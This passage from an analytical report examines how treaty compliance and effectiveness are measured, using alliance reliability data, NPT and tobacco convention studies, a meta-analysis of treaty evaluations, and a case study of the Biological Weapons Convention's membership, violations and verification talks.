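The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 100 parties instead of 1,000, an observed rate of 13.4% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Dividing by 0.38 increases the margin to about 18 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%, even if the monitors' error rates are known exactly.

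Monitors' error rates are usually unknown, and the correction fails when they are. If monitors found 80% of violations, the same records would imply a true violation rate of about 15%. If they found 20%, the true rate would be 63%, and if they found 13.4%, every party would have to be a violator. We cannot tell from the records alone which is right, because few violations with good detection can produce the same count as many violations with poor detection.

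Estimating how often monitoring detects violations requires cases where the truth emerged in some other way, such as through opened archives or unusually intrusive inspections. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, despite both countries' export controls. Such discoveries show that earlier monitoring missed something, but one case does not give a rate, and detection rates may differ greatly between treaties.

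Better monitoring can also make compliance appear to fall even when no party has changed its behaviour. If monitors in the original example doubled their detection rate to 80%, they would record 254 violators instead of 134, and apparent compliance would drop from 86.6% to 74.6%.

### Agreements without oversight

Many arms control agreements have no monitors at all. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a research centre on nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

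- Verified compliance: an independent body has access and can check what states say.
- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves, and nobody verifies the reports.
- Consultation: parties can raise concerns, but there is no binding procedure.
- No oversight.

The last group was the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements. The team did the analysis in a two-day research sprint in April 2026, so the categories probably need a closer check than there was time for. The count also gives a major nuclear treaty the same weight as a minor regional agreement. Even with a fairly large coding error, though, a substantial share of agreements would still have no built-in source of compliance data.

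Without inspectors, states can still watch each other with satellites and spies, but they are likely to detect a smaller share of violations. This can reverse the ranking of treaties by compliance. Suppose 30% of parties violate both a supervised and an unsupervised agreement, and nobody makes false accusations. If 40% of violations are detected under the supervised agreement and 5% under the unsupervised one, recorded compliance will be 88% and 98.5%, so the unsupervised agreement will seem to have the better record. A researcher who treats "no recorded violation" as compliance would make this mistake for much of the database.

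Leaving out the unsupervised agreements creates a different problem, because the supervised ones are not a random sample. Governments may insist on inspections where they expect cheating, or accept them only where they have little to hide. The supervised agreements also come mostly from one period. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Any compliance rate based on supervised agreements therefore depends heavily on the years around the end of the Cold War, when relations between the main rivals were unusually good.

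A state's own report is partial evidence of compliance. Filing it shows that the state met its duty to report, but the contents may be false, as the Soviet whaling figures were.

### Promises kept in war

Military alliances avoid part of the detection problem because outsiders can usually see who joins the fighting when an ally is attacked. Researchers have therefore calculated how often states keep their alliance promises, and the results show how much the other steps matter.

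The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, measured whether states had joined their allies' wars, and found that states honoured their alliances in only 27% and 23% of cases. But some alliances promise only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to attacks by a particular enemy or in a particular region. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared each state's behaviour with what its treaty had promised, and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time. Most of the difference probably comes from which obligation each study measured behaviour against.

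Their figure covers 1816 to 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) applied much the same approach to 1816 to 2003 and found that states had kept only 50% of their commitments. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, compares the two studies. Both studies count a promise to fight as kept if the ally fought on its partner's side, and as broken if it stayed out or joined the enemy. They count a promise of neutrality as kept if the ally stayed neutral or fought alongside its partner. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rates are much lower for defence pacts, which promise military help against an attack, and lower still after 1945.

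| Study | Period | Promises | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Several types | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Several types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945–2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |

The last figure means six promises kept out of 43, and it depends on coding details. For example, Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used a list of wars that counts a state as a participant if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. That list left New Zealand out of the Korean War, so they counted its alliance with Australia and the United States as violated. Storm notes that a later version of the list includes New Zealand, which would raise the number of promises kept to seven, or 16%.

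The dataset also doesn't count help short of fighting as compliance. When China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958, the United States supplied Taiwan with artillery and with air-to-air missiles that helped it win air battles. The dataset still records the alliance as violated, although the treaty said only that each party would "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes". Storm concludes that this may have obliged the parties to use force, but that the extent of the duty is far from clear.

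The 43 cases are also not fully independent, because they come from about 20 wars, and six are from the Six-Day War of 1967. The Arab League's defence pact is counted as violated seven times, once for each war in which it was invoked. Removing those seven cases would raise the rate only to 17%, so the pact alone does not explain the low figure.

A newer study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds 2025), gives a more favourable estimate. Using updated data and several sets of coding rules, it estimated that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. It too found lower reliability after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members, and attributes the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases. The study calculated rates both by alliance and by ally. If nine of an attacked state's ten allies send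 troops, a strict count by alliance records one failure, while a count by ally records 90% compliance.

All these studies are limited because they observe promises only after a war has begun. A potential attacker is more willing to attack a state whose allies seem likely to stay out of the war. Suppose that states would honour 80 out of 100 alliances in a war, and that attackers challenge 5% of these reliable alliances and 50% of the unreliable ones. A researcher would then observe 4 reliable and 10 unreliable alliances, and find that states kept 4 of 14 promises, or 29%, although they would have kept 80% if all 100 alliances had been tested.

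The sample of tested alliances has become narrower over time. By Storm's count, wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active between 1816 and 1944, but only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. Wars tested 5 of the United States' 19 defence alliances, and NATO is not one of the five. The NATO allies invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but a terrorist attack does not count as a war between states.

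Storm argues that an alliance that deters attack should count as reliable. Selection probably makes the observed rates too low, but an alliance may also have gone untested because no one wanted to attack its members anyway. The 14% figure is best read as an estimate of how often states kept their defence promises once a war triggered them. It does not measure how often states would have kept the promises that were never tested.

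## How effectiveness is estimated

A treaty can do well on compliance and badly on effectiveness, or the reverse. Suppose a state would emit 100 units of a pollutant each year if no treaty existed, and consider two possible limits:

| Treaty limit | Cut required | Actual emissions | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | None | 100 units | Full | None |
| 50 units | 50 units | 60 units | Violation, by 10 units | 40 units removed |

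A researcher who measured only compliance would rate the first treaty higher, even though it changed nothing. The second column shows each treaty's depth, or how much it requires parties to change what they would otherwise have done.

The whaling agreements resemble the first row because their quotas were undemanding. Raustiala notes that the Soviet Union may have substantially exceeded even those quotas, so in its case the agreements may have produced neither compliance nor restraint.

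A treaty's baseline can also make compliance easy. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol, which measured cuts in greenhouse gas emissions against 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply by the time it ratified the protocol, because its economy collapsed after 1990. In negotiations over acid rain, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed.

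Meyer focuses more on cases like the one in the second row. Governments sometimes join a treaty knowing that they will fall short, because they want foreign aid or outside pressure for reform. The government of a new democracy may join a human rights treaty to restrain its successors. If a later government commits fewer abuses than it otherwise would have, but still commits some, it violates the treaty even though the treaty has reduced abuses. Some environmental treaties encourage partial progress by penalising deliberate violations while helping states that try to comply but fail. Hafner-Burton, Victor and Lupu (2011), in *Political Science Research on International Law*, write that some of the most effective legal institutions have very low formal compliance. Meyer mainly explains how a treaty can be effective despite violations and does not estimate how often this happens.

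### Depth and enforcement

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) makes the best-known argument that high compliance may be a sign of shallow treaties. It was a reply to the managerial view, whose supporters cited high compliance as evidence that treaties need little enforcement.

A high compliance rate could mean that states will keep any promise without enforcement, or that they only make promises that need no enforcement. Downs and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose what they agree to, and they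 rarely spend years negotiating rules that they expect to break.

A simple model explains why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. Each benefits from the agreement, but in any one period it would do even better by raising its own tariff while the other keeps its tariff low. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for *k* periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

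one-period gain from cheating ≤ benefit of the treaty per period × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*^*k*)

Here *δ* is the discount factor, the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95. At that value, a state that cheats loses 1.85 periods' worth of benefits (0.95 + 0.90) under a two-period suspension and 19 periods' worth under a permanent one. As the agreed cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the suspension has to get longer. In their example, two periods are enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5%, but even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than 37.19%. These figures depend on the values chosen for the example, but deeper cuts need longer punishments whenever the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit.

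Downs's follow-up article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes enforcement in this sense as a deterrent strategy intended to prevent violations, so it does not require frequent punishment.

The evidence comes from prominent agreements. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers. The second, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. In trade, by contrast, depth and enforcement increased together. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization (WTO), they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

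Downs and his co-authors also reinterpret a case that supporters of the managerial view often cite, the rule requiring oil tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The rule was easy to check, but the penalty for breaking it was also strong. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate or turn it away, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

Several arms control treaties are harder to fit into this argument. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Neither had strong enforcement provisions. Downs and his co-authors accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but question whether these were as deep as they look, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. They write that nobody would measure NATO's depth by comparing Germany's behaviour during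 and after the Second World War. This is a fair objection to using Soviet policy in the early 1980s as the counterfactual for the 1990s, but it is less convincing for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

They also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have led to more cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. A deep agreement can therefore survive without much enforcement if the parties lose interest in breaking it.

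Depth is also hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and his co-authors suggest estimating this from conditions when states signed the treaty, or from the earlier trend, though they call both methods crude. Calling a treaty shallow simply because its parties comply would be circular. They avoid this by looking at what particular treaties required, but a handful of well-known treaties cannot show how shallow treaties are in general. Still, a compliance rate is poor evidence of effectiveness unless it comes with an estimate of depth.

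### Scoring a treaty against the best possible result

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a score in 2000 that places a treaty's result on a scale between what would have happened without it and the best achievable outcome:

score = (actual − no-treaty) / (optimum − no-treaty)

A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it achieved the optimum. Suppose the best level of emissions in the earlier example is 30 units. The treaty with a limit of 50 then scores (60 − 100) / (30 − 100), or 0.57, and the treaty with a limit of 100 scores 0. The formula does not include the legal limit, so a treaty can score well even if a state violates it.

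The main weakness is that a researcher can observe only one of the three inputs. If the state would have emitted 80 units without the treaty rather than 100, the score falls to 0.40. If the no-treaty level is 100 but the optimum is 50, the score rises to 0.80. Experts can easily disagree by that much about the optimum, because it depends on how they weigh environmental damage against the cost of preventing it. An arms treaty would be even harder to score, since rival governments may not agree on the best outcome.

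The score is especially unstable when the no-treaty level is close to the optimum. With a no-treaty level of 35, actual emissions of 32 and an optimum of 30, the score is 0.60. Lowering the no-treaty estimate to 33 reduces the score to 0.33. The score also doesn't measure the size of the problem, so a treaty that solves half of a trivial problem scores the same as a treaty that solves half of a serious one.

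### Why members differ from non-members

One way to estimate the no-treaty level is to look at states that did not join. The problem is that states often join treaties they already mean to keep. A simple comparison therefore mixes two things:

gap between members and non-members = true effect on members + selection bias

Selection bias is the difference that would have existed between members and non-members even without the treaty. Suppose members emit 60 units on average and non-members emit 100. If members would have emitted 70 without the treaty, the treaty accounts for only 10 units of the 40-unit difference, and selection accounts for the other 30.

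The bias can also make a treaty look less effective than it is. If the heaviest polluters join because their neighbours press them to, members might have emitted 120 units without the treaty. The treaty would then have removed 60 units, more than the simple gap of 40.

Political scientists debated this problem in a series of articles about the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement commits governments not to restrict payments for everyday international transactions, such as imports. New members could keep existing restrictions and choose when to accept the obligation, so researchers could compare members that had accepted it with members that had not. In 2000, Simmons found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to impose restrictions, even after she controlled for economic conditions, and she concluded that the legal commitment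 constrained them.

Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that Article VIII mostly screened governments instead of constraining them. On this account, governments accepted the obligation when they already expected to keep payments free. Some reasons for that expectation, such as a finance minister's private intentions, are not in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated the decision to accept and the later behaviour in one statistical model, which allowed unmeasured causes to influence both. In this model, the legal commitment itself had little estimated effect.

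Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, agreed that selection bias was a real problem but argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence that it screens does not show that it fails to constrain. They also argued that von Stein's model relied on strong assumptions about the statistical distribution of the hidden causes, and that its estimates might not approach the true values as the data grew. They instead used matching, which compares governments that accepted the obligation with similar ones that did not, and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

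Simmons and Hopkins are right about the theory, because a large selection bias in the formula does not make the true effect zero. The statistical dispute is harder to settle, because matching makes governments comparable only on characteristics that researchers can measure, and von Stein was worried about the ones they cannot. Researchers can check a method like matching by applying it to an outcome that the treaty could not have influenced. If they still find an "effect", the method has probably failed to remove the selection bias.

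### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The same problem affects studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but Raustiala points out that the treaty only requires many members to keep doing what they already did.

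A second CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why membership data alone are not enough to estimate the treaty's effect. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up little by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian nuclear technology. In a third group of countries, a government with no nuclear ambitions joined and a later government regretted it. The treaty could restrain the second and third groups, but they have good reason to pretend to belong to the first.

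Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They first used countries' characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then matched member and non-member cases that were similar on this and other measures. In the matched data, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, or about 83% lower for members.

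Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is stronger than the earlier evidence. Of 13 previous quantitative studies, six found less proliferation among members, while seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite influential to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their estimate the most credible statistical one so far, but doubts that any statistical method can fully answer the question. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some programmes began, so recoding a few cases can change the results.

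Comparing members with non-members also assumes that the treaty did not affect the non-members. If having fewer nuclear-armed neighbours made non-members feel safer, or if the treaty made nuclear weapons less respectable everywhere, the comparison would miss part of the benefit. The 83% figure is good evidence that the treaty restrained some of its members, but it is not an estimate of how many nuclear powers there would be without the treaty.

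### The tobacco convention

When nearly every country joins a treaty, few non-members remain for comparison, so researchers may have to compare global outcomes before and after the treaty. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, made this comparison for a treaty adopted in 2003 under the World Health Organization (WHO). By the time of the study, 181 countries had joined. The treaty promotes measures such as tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places.

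The team used data on cigarettes smoked per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which had 85% of the world's population and over 95% of its cigarette consumption. Consumption had been falling since about 1985, so a continued decline after 2003 would not by itself be evidence of an effect. The team therefore tested whether the decline became faster after 2003.

Hoffman and colleagues first used interrupted time series analysis, extending the earlier trend past 2003 and looking for a break. They applied it to the year-to-year change in consumption, testing for both a sudden and a gradual shift in that change. Neither was statistically significant for the world as a whole. The estimated sudden shift was an increase of 24 cigarettes per adult in the yearly change, enough to reduce a yearly fall of roughly 30 cigarettes to about 10. The 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 1 cigarette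 to an increase of 49, so a large sudden improvement looks unlikely. The estimate of gradual change is less conclusive. Its interval includes an improvement that grew by about 3 cigarettes each year, which would add up over a decade.

The second method compared actual cigarette consumption with a forecast. The team fitted a model to data from before 2003, then used it to predict each country's later consumption from its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development. By 2008, the average adult was smoking 150 cigarettes a year more than predicted. The difference would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the model's 95% prediction interval, so the forecast was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

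The worldwide average hid large differences between income groups. By 2013, the average adult in high-income countries was smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while the average adult in low- and middle-income countries was smoking over 500 more. The time series analysis also found a worse trend in low- and middle-income countries but no significant improvement in high-income countries as a group, so the apparent success there depends on the method.

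Europe improved under both methods, but the treaty may not be the reason. Countries joining the European Union had to adopt strict tobacco rules at around the same time. In poorer countries, rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that tougher rules in rich countries may have led tobacco companies to concentrate on poorer ones. In that case, the treaty could have reduced smoking in rich countries while increasing it in poorer ones.

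Using 2003 as the starting point could also have hidden an effect, because governments may have changed their policies while negotiating, or only after the treaty bound them. The team therefore repeated the time series analysis with 1999, when negotiations began, and with the year the treaty took effect in each country, but the results barely changed.

Both methods still depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the treaty. The time series analysis assumes the earlier trend would have continued. If smoking would otherwise have stopped falling, a treaty that kept the decline going would appear to have had no effect. The forecast assumes that factors such as income would have affected smoking after 2003 as they did before. Hoffman and colleagues also acknowledge that ten years may be too short a period, and that their data exclude products such as chewing tobacco.

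Consumption data may also miss other benefits of the treaty. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* reports that it was of "paramount importance" when Uruguay had to defend a tobacco control measure before a tribunal. National studies also show that the policies the treaty recommends reduce smoking when governments implement them fully. The null result concerns whether adopting the treaty led governments worldwide to do more to implement these policies than they would have done anyway. It is reasonable evidence against a large worldwide effect in the first decade, but weak evidence that the treaty made no difference.

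### A review of 224 evaluations

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Hoffman's team, draws on 224 evaluations of treaties between more than two countries, which the team gathered over ten years. The team combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier answered "Not really" when the magazine Nautilus asked him the title question of its article *Do International Treaties Work?*

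In the review, an "effect" is a treaty-associated change in the outcome a study measured, such as trade, pollution or child labour. It counts as intended if it is in the direction the treaty was meant to produce. Because these outcomes have different units, the review makes the results comparable by converting each to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A Z-statistic therefore depends on precision as well as effect size. If two treaties are each estimated to reduce pollution by 2%, with standard errors of 0.5 and 2 percentage points, their Z-statistics are 4 and 1. Only the first result is statistically significant, although the estimated reductions are the same.

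Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises the results by subject. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Surprisingly, the studies found that GATT was associated with less child labour and the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with more. Selection could explain part of this contrast, since the governments that joined GATT may have differed from those that joined the Convention.

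Two things might explain why trade and finance are different. When a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners lose sales and can raise their own tariffs in response, whereas governments usually lose little when another government mistreats its own citizens, so they have less reason to act. Trade is also easier to measure than torture or secret weapons research, so studies are more likely to detect an effect. But the result does not settle how much trade treaties achieve. Economists still disagree about how much WTO membership increases trade, and their estimates vary with the data and controls they use.

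Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only feature of treaty design that appeared to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no comparable association with better results. The review's protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already included the comparisons by subject and by enforcement, so the researchers did not choose them after seeing the results.

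This finding supports Downs and his co-authors, but it has its own selection problem. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they are already serious about cooperating, and that commitment could explain the better results. Adding a penalty clause to a treaty that governments do not want to keep might achieve much less. The finding on transparency should also be interpreted cautiously, because governments may need monitoring to know when to enforce a treaty.

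Studies also found larger effects when they measured change from the signing of a treaty than when they measured it from ratification or entry into force. The team suggests that negotiating and signing influence governments more than the later legal obligation does. But governments may sign treaties when they are already changing their policies, in which case part of the apparent effect would have occurred anyway.

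The review's "mostly failed" finding does not give forecasters a base rate, such as an 80% chance that a new treaty will fail, because the review averages study results and does not classify each treaty as a success or failure. Suppose researchers examine ten treaties, of which five improve an outcome by 4 points and five do nothing. The average improvement is 2 points. If the confidence interval runs from −1 to 5, the researchers will report no significant effect for the group, even though half the treaties worked.

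The studies also do not represent all treaties equally. Researchers study famous agreements repeatedly, as the 13 earlier studies of the NPT illustrate, and most agreements not at all. Even if each of the 224 studies had examined a different treaty, they would cover fewer than one in a thousand of the world's 250,000 or more. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or "have been insufficiently studied". Estimating a failure rate would require separating the treaties that have not worked from those that have not been studied enough.

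## The Biological Weapons Convention and other agreements whose outcomes differ

No member has ever left the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, secretly violated it for as long as the Soviet state existed. Whether the treaty changed what other governments did is still in dispute. The BWC is a good case to score in detail because it has more than fifty years of history and gives different results for survival, compliance and effectiveness.

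Under Article I, parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that peaceful or protective work cannot justify, or weapons designed to deliver them. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and knowing what it is growing does not always show whether a state is complying.

### Membership since 1975

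The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts 189 parties in its *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI counts 190 parties in *Biological weapons and health security threats*, while the United States counts one fewer than the UN because it rejects the Palestinian accession.

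No party has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, although Article XIII allows a state to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. At the 2022 review conference, Russia announced its "withdrawal" from the Eastern European Group, one of the caucuses in which parties prepare for meetings. UNODA records that Russia then formed a "Group of One". A count of exits based on searching documents for "withdrawal" would have to exclude this announcement, because Russia remained a party to the Convention.

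If membership has averaged about 140, the treaty has had about 7,000 party-years without an exit. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, statisticians often take 3/*n* as the upper limit on its rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Here the limit is 3/7,000, or about 0.04% a year, which is less than half the roughly 0.1% that is normal for multilateral treaties. The true risk could be higher because exits can cluster.

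Membership is also very cheap. UNODA estimates that Chad would owe $64 a year if it joined, and Israel about $12,000. The convention has no inspectors and no organisation to carry it out, only a support unit that the parties agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three staff to four. A government that had lost all interest in the treaty, or was violating it, would save almost nothing by leaving.

### Violations and accusations

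The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s, while it was negotiating and signing the convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. The US government listed the programme as a treaty violation in a 1984 report to Congress, but outsiders learned its scale only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

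Iraq is harder to code. It signed in 1972 but ratified only in June 1991, after the Security Council's ceasefire terms for the Gulf War invited it to do so. By then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. It was only a signatory at the time, so a strict count of violations by parties would leave out its most serious conduct. The count would include its conduct after ratification, when it hid the programme from UN inspectors until 1995 and kept its main production plant, disguised as an animal feed factory, until the inspectors demolished it in 1996. Those inspectors worked for the Security Council and had powers that the BWC does not provide.

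South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a smaller programme in the 1980s.

The main continuing source of judgments is the US government. In its annual compliance report, the US State Department (2025) assessed these four states for 2024:

- Russia has an offensive programme and is in violation. In the department's view, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it.
- North Korea has an offensive programme and is in violation.
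- China has conducted toxin research with possible military uses, which raises concerns, and has not shown that it eliminated an earlier programme.
- Iran has conducted work that raises concerns, although the department finds it difficult to separate permitted from prohibited activities.

The public evidence is mostly circumstantial. In Russia's case, for example, the department cites renovation at a military institute that once studied viruses as weapons, and Russian declarations that omit military sites. Both are consistent with an offensive programme, but a secretive defensive programme might look similar. The department may well have better evidence that it cannot publish.

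The accused governments deny having offensive programmes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that China has consistently stood for the complete prohibition of all weapons of mass destruction. Russia, in turn, accuses Ukraine of having violated the convention in US-funded laboratories. In June 2026 the Russian Defence Ministry said newly declassified American documents supported this claim, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Public health laboratories study those diseases too, so the map would not establish a breach.

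American findings have also been wrong. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but investigators later found none. The list of suspects also changes. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the State Department named six states in connection with the BWC for 2002 and 2003. They included Cuba and Syria, which are not among the four in the 2025 report.

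If the current findings are right, two of the 186 parties that the United States recognised at the end of 2024 were in violation, which gives a compliance rate of 98.9%. Counting by party-years gives a similar rate. Russia and its Soviet predecessor would account for about 50 years of violation, North Korea for 38, South Africa for roughly 12 and Iraq for about five, for a total of 105 out of 7,000 party-years. But the same findings imply that there has never been a year in which every party complied. The compliance rate is also lower among the five permanent members of the Security Council, where the United States considers one in violation and has concerns about another.

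### Declarations

Since 1987, parties have exchanged information annually on high-security laboratories, defensive research, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. These declarations, known as confidence-building measures, are the closest thing the BWC has to routine compliance data.

Participation in the BWC's confidence-building measures has improved. In every year until 2021, fewer than half of the parties filed declarations, according to *BWC confidence building measures*. Richard Guthrie's report for CBW Events, *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), gives 106 declarations for 2023 and 113 for 2024, or about 60% of parties. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025) gives 108 for 2025 as of 12 September that year.

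The 60% figure measures participation in the exchange, not compliance with the treaty. The parties created the exchange at a review conference and not in the treaty itself, so a state that files nothing breaks a political commitment but not a legal duty. Filing also does not show that a state obeys Article I. The State Department notes that China has filed every year since 1989 without ever mentioning a past weapons programme, and that Russia keeps reporting "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. CBW Events describes broad agreement that the declarations lack the detail needed to judge compliance.

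Sources can even disagree about which states have filed declarations. The State Department wrote in April 2025 that Iran had submitted only two since 2011, in 2016 and 2021. In September, the Implementation Support Unit, which collects the declarations, listed Iran among the states that had filed in at least three of the previous five years. Iran also filed in 2025, but by the State Department's count that would make only two in five years. Either one source is mistaken or Iran submitted some earlier declarations late.

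### The failed protocol and the working group

In the 1990s, governments tried to add verification to the convention. The Ad Hoc Group spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defensive research and commercial secrets. The group worked by consensus, and CBW Events (2025) notes that without that rule it could have continued, as several delegates wanted.

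The subject returned in 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention, with seven topics that include compliance and verification. The group also works by consensus, and although the vast majority of delegations have broadly supported the direction of the talks, Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In December 2025, the annual meeting of the parties could not agree on its programme of work or its rules of procedure. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) shows that the meeting adopted its report on the first of its three scheduled days.

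The working group's ninth session, in August 2026, went better. By its end, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until delegates accept the whole text. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology as a major remaining dispute. Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep the right to refuse transfers.

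The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the next review conference will consider the results in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not lead to laboratory inspections soon, because much of the verification text that delegates settled in August concerns what future discussions of verification might cover.

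### Did the convention prevent weapons programmes?

Few governments are known to have acquired biological weapons since 1975, although many people expected them to spread. Guthrie argues in CBW Events that the BWC played a major part in this success despite its weak institutions. Some evidence supports the idea that it established a norm. No government now says openly that it has or wants biological weapons, and Russia uses the convention as the standard when it accuses Ukraine. The treaty also gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for pressing Yeltsin. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let them visit suspected sites, though the visits ended within a few years.

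The case against crediting the convention with disarmament is that Britain and the United States had already renounced biological weapons. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s. President Richard Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Military planners had reasons to do without them, since germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops, and a country with nuclear weapons already had a stronger deterrent. The Soviet programme, the largest that the treaty should have closed, grew instead. Soviet leaders may even have seen a secret programme as more valuable once their main rival had stopped.

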